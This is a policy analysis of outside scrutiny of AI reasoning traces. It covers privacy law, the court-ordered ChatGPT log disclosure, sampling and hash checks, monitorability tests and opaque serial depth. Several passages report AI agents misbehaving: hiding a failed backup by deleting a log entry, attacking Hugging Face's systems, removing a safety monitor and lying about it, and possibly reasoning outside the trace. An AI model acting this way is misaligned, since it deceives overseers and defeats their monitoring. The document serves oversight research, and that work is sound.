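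The developer could publish the sentence "In one test, an agent deleted a log entry to hide a failed backup" and withhold the original. That would protect the method and reveal the misconduct, but it would omit the cause, which was that the agent's training had penalised open problems. Other developers with similar grading rules would benefit from a warning. A better public version would add that the grading rule had given the agent a reason to hide problems, without mentioning the hourly list. A regulator or vetted evaluator could read the full passage and confirm that the public version was fair.

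If the developer published nothing, an employee might leak the passage. EU law protects people who disclose a trade secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they acted to protect the general public interest. It is uncertain whether an AI agent's behaviour in a test counts as misconduct. The employee would have a stronger defence if the company had told the AI Office that its agents never tampered with logs, because the passage would then be evidence that the company had misled a regulator. Leaking the entire training run would be much harder to justify, since most of it would reveal the company's methods and nothing about the deception.

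## Personal data in logged reasoning

A developer that is willing to disclose its own trade secrets still can't waive the privacy of the people its models write about. This problem arises mainly with deployment logs, since tests rarely involve real users.

### How personal data gets into a trace

Users type in a lot of personal data about themselves and other people. An agent finds more when it opens files, searches an inbox or calls another tool. The model can also combine these details in its reasoning, write down a conclusion that nobody gave it, and leave it out of its answer.

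In a hypothetical case, the manager of a village clinic asks an agent to plan the autumn rota. She leaves out names and writes only that Employee 7, the midwife, can't work some Tuesdays. The agent opens the clinic's calendar and finds that Employee 7 has an appointment on Ward 4 of the city hospital every third Tuesday until October. It then checks the hospital's website. Its answer contains only the shifts, but its trace includes the lines "Ward 4 is the cancer day unit. Every third Tuesday, so probably chemotherapy. Leave that out of the rota."

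Removing the midwife's name did not protect her, because the village has only one midwife and any neighbour who read the trace would know who she was. The trace also contains a guessed diagnosis that appears in neither the prompt nor the calendar, and a filter that looks for names and numbers would miss it. The guess could be wrong, for example if she is driving her mother to the hospital, but it could still harm her if it leaked.

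Real conversations can also reveal who a user is, even after the account details are deleted. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* describes one, reported by The Washington Post, in which ChatGPT drafted a complaint to a senior police officer. The conversation included the names of the user's children.

### How often traces leak

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models as personal assistants. They invented 20 people, each with 26 items of data such as age and health conditions, and eight tasks such as booking a restaurant table. For each of the 4,160 combinations of person, item and task, they asked the model about sharing the item. They also told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values.

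The eight reasoning models mostly did not follow that instruction. Private data appeared in 19 to 78 percent of their traces, while placeholders appeared in at most about 5 percent. The researchers examined 100 leaks in traces by hand and found that about three-quarters were simple repetition, as when a model that had to decide whether to share the user's age first wrote the age down. The test may therefore overstate leakage in ordinary use, where few prompts ask about a specific private detail.

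When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score of the answers rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces that used private data also rose, by about 12 points. A developer that checked only the answers would think privacy had improved.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested whether models keep personal records private. Each model received three synthetic records, as it might in a hospital's patient portal, and was told to disclose personal data only to the person it concerned. A logged-in user then tried to get someone else's data. In the four model families with a reasoning mode, 3 to 49 percent of complete replies leaked protected information in the reasoning trace but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning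 made no significant difference.

Most of these replies were responses to deliberate attacks, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use. But one model, Olmo 3 7B Think, also reproduced protected records in up to 32 percent of its replies to questions that had nothing to do with personal data. This makes it risky to show users the raw traces from their own conversations, because a patient could read another patient's diagnosis.

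*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examined sensitive conclusions that agents draw by combining fragments of information, as the clinic's agent did. It tested four models on 1,000 cases. With reasoning turned on, the share of answers that leaked such a conclusion fell from 89.4 to 81.4 percent, but some traces contained a conclusion that the answer left out.

### What the GDPR requires

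The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to developers outside the EU if they offer services to people there. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam candidate's script, the Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. The agent's guess about chemotherapy is therefore personal data about the midwife, even if it is wrong. It is probably also health data, because the Court held in 2022 that information that only indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can still count as sensitive.

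Anyone who shares health data needs both an ordinary legal basis and an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent. Companies often rely on "legitimate interests" as the ordinary basis, and safety research could qualify. But legitimate interests are not an Article 9 exception, so they alone can't justify sharing the midwife's trace.

Whether someone is identifiable can depend on who is reading. In a 2025 case about the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice accepted that data with names replaced by codes may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An evaluator in a closed room in California might be unable to find out who Employee 7 is, but the midwife's neighbours could. A developer therefore has to anonymise a trace much more thoroughly before publishing it than before showing it to an evaluator.

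The GDPR also limits the purposes for which companies can use data. The clinic supplied its calendar to get a rota. Legally, the clinic is normally the controller, which decides how to use the data, and the developer is its processor, which may act only on the clinic's instructions and so couldn't pass the trace to an evaluator on its own initiative. The developer has more freedom with its own consumer chatbot, because there it is the controller. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are proper safeguards, but the developer may still share only the data that the research needs.

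The table applies these general rules to each kind of recipient. Its entries are inferences from the regulation, not official guidance. Sensitive data would also need an Article 9 exception.

| Recipient | Likely legal basis | Purpose and minimisation | Transfers outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Legal obligation if the European Commission makes a binding request; otherwise legitimate interests | Only what the inquiry needs | Usually none |
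| Contractor acting on the developer's instructions | The developer's own basis, plus a processing contract | Only the tasks that the developer sets | Needs an EU adequacy decision or safeguards such as standard contractual clauses |
| Independent evaluator | Its own basis, probably legitimate interests | The agreed research questions and the least data that can answer them | The same as for a contractor |
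| Everyone, through raw traces | Consent, and hardly anything else | Nobody can limit later use or recall the copies | No contract can bind readers around the world |
| Everyone, through aggregate scores | None for truly anonymous figures, but the developer needs one to compute them | Groups large enough to hide individuals | None for anonymous figures |

A public authority can have the clearest legal basis for access, but that doesn't entitle it to all the data. Under the GDPR's introduction, authorities' requests should give reasons, be occasional and not cover an entire filing system. A permanent feed of all ChatGPT traces to the AI Office would be hard to reconcile with those limits. The office must also follow a separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, which imposes similar duties.

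Evaluators take on more responsibility as they become more independent. A contractor that runs the developer's tests is a processor, but an organisation such as METR, which chooses its own questions and methods, would probably be a controller. It would then need its own legal basis and might have to answer requests from the people whose data it held. Anthropic's agreement with METR avoids much of this by excluding customer data, but this also means METR's staff can't check how Claude behaves with customers.

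### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs

A court can also compel a company to hand over logs. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and eventually agreed to 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes these as randomly chosen consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.

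The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers should see. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, along with general data about how people had used ChatGPT in the rest. In a December court filing, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations were particularly relevant. That would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations in the sample.

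Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that Wang considered the other conversations relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, since they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers' work. Stein found that three safeguards adequately protected users:

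- The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held.
- OpenAI would remove identifying details.
- A protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the material.

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company added controls against copying and printing irrelevant data. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants could read the conversations.

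Stein also pointed out that users had voluntarily submitted their conversations to OpenAI. This argument is much weaker for the people whom users write about, such as the midwife in the clinic example, who submitted nothing. Stein reviewed only whether Wang had made a clear error or misapplied the law, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had done neither.

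OpenAI had warned that its process for removing identifying details would leave private information that doesn't identify anyone by itself, such as a user's finances or immigration status. But the version it delivered in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). OpenAI delivered a new version a week later.

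In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. In their July motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after Wang had ordered it to preserve them. They also allege that OpenAI already had 78 million conversations with the identifying details removed while it was resisting disclosure on privacy grounds.

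OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to Crane-Newman, a reporter at one of the newspapers suing the company (*Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*). In August, OpenAI urged the court to reject the sanctions (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). Rijo reported on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the case without a trial (2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

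The 20 million logs probably didn't include hidden reasoning traces. The publishers asked for "user queries paired with responses", and OpenAI described each conversation as a series of prompts and outputs. OpenAI released its first reasoning model on 12 September 2024, so only about the last 11 weeks of the sample could have contained traces. OpenAI had collected the 78 million conversations by June 2023, before that release. But Stein's reasoning could apply to stored traces if they were relevant to a later case.

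In its public answers about the case, OpenAI raised but did not resolve whether the order violated the GDPR. A US court order is not a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, because the term covers only obligations in EU or member state law. For any EU users' conversations in the sample, OpenAI would have needed another legal basis, such as legitimate interests. It might also have relied on an exception that allows transfers necessary for legal claims.

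### Ways to share evidence and protect people

Developers have several ways to keep personal data away from outside readers. Each loses some of the evidence that makes deployment logs valuable.

| Method | How it protects people | What safety evidence it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation transcripts only | The tests involve no real users | Misbehaviour that happens only in real use |
| Synthetic users | Testers invent people with realistic files and histories | Situations that the testers didn't think of |
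| Consent | Users choose which conversations to donate | Conversations that people want to keep private |
| Redaction | Software or staff remove private passages | Context that a monitor may need |
| Aggregate analysis | Software reads the logs and outsiders see only counts | Misbehaviour that the software can't recognise, and the words behind each count |
| Secure room | Vetted readers can't take copies away | Most of the archive, because few people can read it |

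The loss is greatest for rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model seriously deceives its user in one of every 100,000 real conversations. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 cases. If people donated 50,000 typical conversations, there would be a 61 percent chance that none contained a case. The real chance could be higher, because people may be less willing to donate conversations about their health, money or legal problems, where deception could do the most harm. A donor's consent also doesn't cover other people mentioned in the conversation.

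More tests with synthetic users, and more evaluation transcripts, can't solve this problem on their own, because testers may never create the situation that leads to the deception. Synthetic users are more useful once someone knows what to look for. An evaluator who heard that agents were misusing medical appointments could simulate 1,000 clinics and measure how often it happened, without reading real patients' records.

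Redaction can also mislead a monitor. If software removed the medical details from the clinic agent's trace, the remaining text would be "[Removed]. Leave that out of the rota." The agent would then seem to be hiding something from its user, when it was only being discreet. A label such as "[health information about an employee]" would preserve the meaning better, but the midwife's neighbours would still learn from it that she had a health problem.

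Developers cannot rely on one filter to catch personal data in every model's reasoning traces. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared simple rules, small classifiers and language models, and none was the best filter for every reasoning model. An Opus model caught the largest share of leaks. GLiNER2, a tool for extracting information such as names, gave the best protection when riskier data counted for more. Both failed on some models' traces, including DeepSeek-R1's.

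Redacting traces before the models answered also reduced their usefulness by about 8 percentage points on average when Green and colleagues tested it. A developer can avoid this loss by keeping the original trace and redacting a copy for outside readers after the model has answered.

Aggregate analysis is the best way to search a very large archive, but people still need to check what the software finds. Suppose an archive holds about 20 million conversations, 200 of them deceptive, and an automated monitor catches 90 percent of the deceptive ones but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 honest ones. It would flag 180 deceptive conversations and about 20,000 honest ones. Vetted evaluators could read a sample of the flagged logs in a secure room, along with some the monitor did not flag, and publish error rates without quoting anyone's conversation. This method preserves more evidence about real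 use than the others, but it requires a lawful basis for letting the evaluators read the logs.

The copyright case also shows that a secure room can be burdensome. OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco, where the law firms for The Times and the Daily News papers had no offices. The publishers complain of numerous cross-country trips and dozens of emails and calls. A developer could reduce this burden by offering rooms in several cities and suitable search tools.

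### When privacy is a good reason to refuse

OpenAI's objections in the copyright case are a strong argument against publishing deployment logs. A conversation about someone's immigration status can still harm them after names are removed, and neither the user nor the people mentioned can get the text back once others have copied it. Even controlled access can lead to leaks, so the benefit to safety has to justify the risk of adding each reader.

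The opposing view is that companies cite privacy when they have other reasons for secrecy. The publishers accuse OpenAI of this, and Wang was also suspicious. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind about handing over the 20 million logs or never intended to, and that neither possibility reflected well on it. But she was commenting on OpenAI's conduct in a lawsuit, which doesn't show that its privacy concerns were false, and she described users' privacy interests as sincere.

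Privacy is usually a poor reason to refuse access to evaluation transcripts. OpenAI did not list users' privacy among its reasons when it began hiding traces in 2024. Some tests involve real people's data, such as when an agent searches the web or, as in the Hugging Face incident, breaks into a real company's systems. But a developer can check 500 test transcripts by hand before releasing them, which it could not do with 20 million conversations. If it still withholds a transcript for privacy reasons, it should be able to explain what kind of personal data the transcript contains and why redaction wouldn't be enough.

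## Whether outsiders can check a claim that reasoning is monitorable

Even if a developer solved the problems of copying, trade secrets and privacy, outsiders who read its traces might still be unable to tell whether its model's reasoning is monitorable. The claim has five parts, which need different evidence:

- The traces that outsiders receive are raw and complete.
- People can read and understand them.
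- They matter to the result, so the model isn't doing its important reasoning elsewhere.
- Monitors catch misbehaviour in them.
- Training has not taught the model to disguise its reasoning.

The table shows what four kinds of outsider could confirm. The entry for the regulator applies when it has only the developer's documents. If the European Commission used its power to evaluate a model, its officials could confirm at least as much as an outside evaluator.

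| Part of the claim | Reader of public scores | Regulator with documents | Evaluator with raw traces | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw and complete | Nothing | What the developer has formally stated | That its own tests produce traces of the expected length and style | Whether the traces match the company's internal records |
| Readable | Only that the developer reports a good score | A few samples, if they include traces | Yes, on its own tests | Yes, including internal agents and training if its agreement covers them |
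| Matter to the result | Only reported test scores | What the architecture would allow | Whether changing a trace changes the answer, if the developer permits such tests | The same on more models, and the architecture if the developer shares it |
| Monitors catch misbehaviour | Only a reported detection rate | How the monitor works and its known weaknesses | How well its own monitor does on its own tests | Whether the developer's monitor is running, and some of what it misses |
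| Training has not taught disguise | Nothing | Whether the described training method rewards particular traces | Very little from the finished model | Whether rewards depended on traces, in the runs it can examine |

Davies and Bearman scored how well outsiders could verify each part of the claim, out of 5. Access to raw traces scored 5, legibility and the main tests of faithfulness scored 4, architecture and detection rates scored 3, and training pressure on traces scored 1. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that outsiders will find training pressure much the hardest part to check.

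Outsiders need evidence for several parts of the claim. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that a developer first show that its model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write a trace, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous capability the trace makes possible. Without the first step, a high detection rate would be weak evidence of safety, because the model might be able to cause harm without writing anything down.

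A model can also be monitorable without anyone monitoring it. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. Outsiders could not have learned from a public detection rate that the monitor was off. Davies and Bearman want developers to report any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use in production, but only someone with access to the company's systems could confirm that such a report is accurate.

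### How many traces a reader needs

If a model misbehaves in a proportion p of its traces, a reader who receives n of them at random has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of seeing at least one case. If p is 1 percent, the five samples that a Model Report must include from each relevant evaluation give a chance of about 4.9 percent. A reader would need 299 traces for a 95 percent chance.

Readers also miss things. In the invented `days_between` trace, the sentence about 2028 is one of nine, but in a trace of 20,000 tokens it might be one of a thousand. If readers recognise only half the cases, they need to read roughly twice as many traces. The last column of the table assumes six people who each read five traces a day.

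| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that five traces include a case | Traces for a 95% chance, if the reader recognises every case | Traces for a 95% chance, if the reader recognises half | Working days for six people, recognising half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 299 | 598 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 29,956 | 59,914 | About 2,000 |

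Evaluators can estimate how much misbehaviour they miss by mixing in traces known to contain it. If a colleague plants 40 such traces and the evaluators find 20, they should use the figures that assume they recognise half of misbehaving traces.

The total number of traces a regulator samples can overstate its chance of finding a behaviour. The 200 traces from 40 evaluations in the earlier example would have an 87 percent chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of traces in every evaluation. But if the behaviour occurs at that rate in only one evaluation, only five of the 200 traces could show it, and the chance falls back to 4.9 percent.

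These calculations don't work if the developer chooses the traces. If 100 of the 10,000 traces in an archive show deception, a developer could hand over 299 of the other 9,900. The reader would then have no chance of finding deception, although the formula gives 95 percent. An honest choice can also distort the sample, as OpenAI's first search for the Hugging Face transcripts did. Under the EU Code of Practice, the developer draws the samples itself. It would be safer if the developer supplied a numbered list of every trace and let the readers pick the numbers.

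The formula also assumes the traces are independent. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were working on the same problem and exchanging messages, so 1,300 of their transcripts are weaker evidence about the model's general behaviour than 1,300 from unrelated tasks.

An automated monitor can help by reading every transcript first. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a monitor estimates the probability that each transcript should be flagged. METR sets the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of runs in which the agent does only its assigned task. The six tasks would take a person between two minutes and four hours.

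Suppose evaluators used a monitor with that threshold on an archive of 141,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 showed misbehaviour. If the monitor caught half the bad transcripts, it would flag about 70 of them, along with about 7,000 that showed no misbehaviour. About 1 percent of the flagged transcripts would then be bad, so people could read about 300 of those instead of 2,995 from the whole archive and have about the same chance of finding a bad one. They would still have to read some unflagged transcripts to learn what kinds of misbehaviour the monitor misses.

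### Whether the traces are genuine

A random sample of traces is not much use if the traces aren't the originals. A developer could edit a trace or pass off a summary as the original, and an honest mistake in collecting the files could make the sample just as misleading.

Evaluators can check an archive of traces by running the same prompts again. A model rarely writes the same trace twice, so they would have to compare many old and new traces for length, style and how often particular behaviours appear. If the model admitted to a shortcut in 2 of 100 archived traces but 20 of 100 new ones, the developer would need to explain the difference. METR has generated its own traces on developers' internal models, but it does not appear to have used them to authenticate an archive. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rerun the main model from the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had shut it down.

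Evaluators can also compare a trace's length with the number of reasoning tokens billed, as Panfilov and colleagues did with the hidden reasoning they recovered. This comparison would expose a summary passed off as a raw trace, but not a sentence replaced with another of the same length. It also relies on a token count that the developer supplies.

Hashes would give stronger protection against later editing. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. A developer could compute a fingerprint as soon as the model finished each trace and deposit it with an outside body, along with a digital signature to show who had supplied it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the text. An evaluator who later received the trace could recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matched the deposited one.

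This would also solve much of the sampling problem. Once the developer had deposited fingerprints for all 141,000 transcripts, the evaluator could pick 299 at random and the developer would have to produce exactly those files. From the fingerprints alone, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the developer had deposited one for every trace, or whether the text was genuine when it was logged. No developer appears to have publicly adopted such a scheme for reasoning traces.

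The leading companies already send customers encrypted copies of the reasoning. An evaluator could collect some of these copies from willing customers, watch the developer decrypt them, and compare the results with the archive. There is no public record of anyone doing this.

Investigators have used on-site inspection. Wijk and colleagues could check OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' messages because the messages were a separate record. To hide a transcript, a developer would also have had to remove the corresponding messages and any replies that mentioned them.

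Models may interfere with records. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. METR argued the same month, according to its *Updates*, that developers should treat tools that record what models do as security-critical infrastructure. For traces, this would mean storing logs where agents can't change them.

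### What OpenAI's tests measure

An outsider who has genuine traces still needs a way to measure how much a monitor can learn from them. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the 2025 paper behind OpenAI's comparison of monitors, designed three kinds of test:

- An intervention test changes something in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and asks whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the behaviour changed.
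- A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome test uses a property of the result that the researchers can measure, such as whether code cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

Intervention tests need the most care because a model may give the same answer with or without the hint. Suppose it chooses a wrong option in 6 of 30 runs without a hint and in 21 of 30 with one. The rate rises by 50 percentage points, from 20 to 70 percent, so the hint probably caused about 71 percent (50/70) of the wrong answers given with it, or 15 of the 21. The score takes this share into account so that a monitor doesn't lose marks for not attributing the other six to the hint.

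The overall score, g-mean², is the same kind of product that Yan and Hewitt used. A monitor that flags 80 percent of the real cases and clears 90 percent of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, so a developer can't improve the score with an indiscriminate monitor.

OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of 100, a smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computing for each answer, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The exact size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one medium-sized model didn't fit the pattern.

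A monitorability score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports how long the model reasoned. A company could publish a good score from long traces while most of its customers used a faster setting that produces short ones.

The result also depends on which model does the monitoring. Larger models were generally better monitors, and monitors improved when they reasoned for longer. They improved faster when they could read the monitored model's trace than when they saw only its actions and answers. An evaluator with a weak monitor could therefore underestimate how much a trace reveals.

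OpenAI acknowledges that each test covers only one aspect of reasoning. Monitorability is also harder to measure in a model that rarely cheats, because there are few cases for the monitor to catch. Researchers can still use neutral tests, such as asking which theorem a model used, but nobody knows how well those predict whether a monitor would catch real misbehaviour.

### What outsiders can reproduce

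Anyone can use the code and test data that Guan and colleagues released in April 2026 to run the tests on an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. With OpenAI's hosted models, outsiders can only test a monitor that reads the model's answers and actions, or one that also reads the summaries of its reasoning. They can't reproduce the scores of a monitor that reads the raw trace, so they can't check how much reading the trace improves monitoring.

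The release includes a demonstration program, but its model and monitor outputs are invented, and OpenAI says it won't maintain the program. Outsiders therefore have to build a working system themselves. OpenAI also withheld some of the tests, and some of those it released are incomplete. For example, the released results for impossible coding tasks cover only the problems from one public benchmark, LiveBench.

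The release is more useful to vetted evaluators. Guan and colleagues published GPT-5.4 Thinking's results on the released tests, using a monitor that reads only the traces. An evaluator with access to that model's raw traces could run the same tests and compare the scores. A mismatch might have an innocent cause, such as a different monitor, but it would give OpenAI a specific result to explain.

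Guan and colleagues at OpenAI chose to measure monitorability instead of faithfulness, which they consider hard or even impossible to measure. They give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can multiply will still follow it. These are good reasons not to demand a perfect record of the computation, but tests of monitorability can't rule out important reasoning that never appears in the trace.

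### How much reasoning could happen outside the trace

A model's architecture limits how much it can work out before it has to write something down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this limit, called opaque serial depth, in a March 2026 paper. Davies and Bearman explain opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without intermediate steps that people can interpret, such as a written trace.

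Suppose a Transformer has 100 layers and each layer counts as one step. Information can pass through at most 100 steps before the model has to write a token, so its opaque serial depth is about 100. If a new design sent the information through the same layers eight times before writing each token, the depth would rise to 800. If the design also carried internal results from one token to the next, the depth would grow with the length of the trace. After 1,000 tokens it could reach 800,000, even if the trace looked the same as before.

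A low depth is good evidence that a model can't do very long chains of reasoning in private, but a high depth shows only that it might be able to, since the model might not have learned to use the extra steps. The measure also counts written tokens as interpretable, so it can't detect a trace that is misleading or unreadable.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would make this measure part of regular outside review. Companies would report the approximate depths of all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would include research prototypes, so that outsiders could learn about a risky design before the company had invested heavily in it. Outside experts would also see the unredacted results of the company's monitorability tests, run their own tests and publish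 their findings, perhaps every six months.

Redwood suggests giving each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. For example, a company could report that its new model was eight times as deep as a certain open model, without revealing how many layers the new model had. The company would also publish its method and apply it to open models, so anyone could check the calculation for those models.

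Evaluators might not need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees might be enough if staff could also report false statements to the evaluator. This would suit companies that guard their designs closely. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic would generally seek to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but considers the risk of accidental leaks high. Interviews are weaker evidence than the design itself, because the evaluator has to speak to the right people and those people have to feel safe talking.

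Redwood accepts that depth is an incomplete measure when several agents work together, because they could pass internal states to one another instead of written messages. This might hide a lot of communication while barely increasing the depth. Redwood therefore wants companies to describe how their agents communicate as well. Another option is to measure what a model can do without a trace and compare this with its overall ability. If a new design improved no-trace performance much more than past trends would predict, the model might be doing more of its reasoning outside the trace.

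A contributor to the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that monitorability tests will overestimate safety if used without information about architecture. (Neuralese is reasoning in internal states instead of words.) The contributor asks whether companies could make commitments about both. That seems sensible, because outsiders need a monitor's score to judge whether it works and a figure for the model's depth to estimate how much it could do without its trace.

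### The perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of its models, called perplexity. It shows how well a base model, one not yet trained to reason at length, predicts the next token of a text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of the −log p penalty that distillation also uses. Lower scores are better.

The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving long-standing mathematics problems. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent, and 0.76 means 47 percent.

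OpenAI's figures can show how quickly its base models are improving, and other companies can sometimes compare their own models against them. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, scored its MAI-2 Base model at 0.819. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same test text and divided it into tokens the same way. This doesn't verify OpenAI's own scores, since Microsoft tested only its own model. The public has neither the test text nor OpenAI's base models.

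Perplexity can't establish that a reasoning trace is readable, faithful or free of training pressure. It also captures little of what reasoning adds to a model's ability. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI introduced reasoning models between the two. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's post acknowledges this weakness.

The release still matters for monitoring because Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to base industry limits partly on the measure, perplexity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he proposed developers agree not to pass these limits until they reach a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to trace monitors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal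 doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Such an agreement would therefore need outsiders who could check claims about monitoring.

### METR's checks of Anthropic's arguments

Outsiders can also examine the argument that connects a developer's evidence to its conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment (behaviour or goals the developer didn't intend) into eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

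Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were in much the same position as a regulator working from documents. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but not whether the description was accurate.

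Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic's feedback. Thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the risk report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Davies and Bearman cite the review when discussing how biased reasoning in a trace can mislead monitors even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

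A review can find more when the reviewers can ask questions. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews with employees. In one case, its questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make traces harder to monitor. More documents might not have revealed these miscommunications, because their writers could have shared the same misunderstanding.

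METR had much more access when it examined another part of the August report, on the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review concerned the pace of research, not traces, but shows that an evaluator can accept a developer's overall conclusion and publicly dispute an important step.

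### What remains hard to check with deep access

Even complete access to a model's internals may not show that its trace is faithful. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, from DeepSeek-14B's activations, whether its trace contained certain steps of security analysis. The classifiers scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores don't establish that the trace reflected the model's internal reasoning. The trace was part of the model's input when the researchers recorded the activations, so the activations might simply have represented the words in that input. Classifiers given only the text also did about as well.

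The effects of training are also hard to isolate. An embedded evaluator can check whether the rewards depended on the traces, but measuring the effect of such rewards may require training another copy of the model without them. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant, but it would be very expensive for the largest models, and outside evaluators couldn't do it without the developer's help. Thezvi quotes OpenAI acknowledging that METR's study of a single training run at OpenAI is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

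Experts can also disagree about what the evidence means. In its October assessment of Anthropic's research, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Evidence from traces could be just as ambiguous. A model that writes "nothing checks it" might be planning to exploit a gap in the tests or to warn the user about it, and it might end up doing neither.

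ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's conclusions without making the evidence public, but this would take up the time of more of the few people qualified to do the work.

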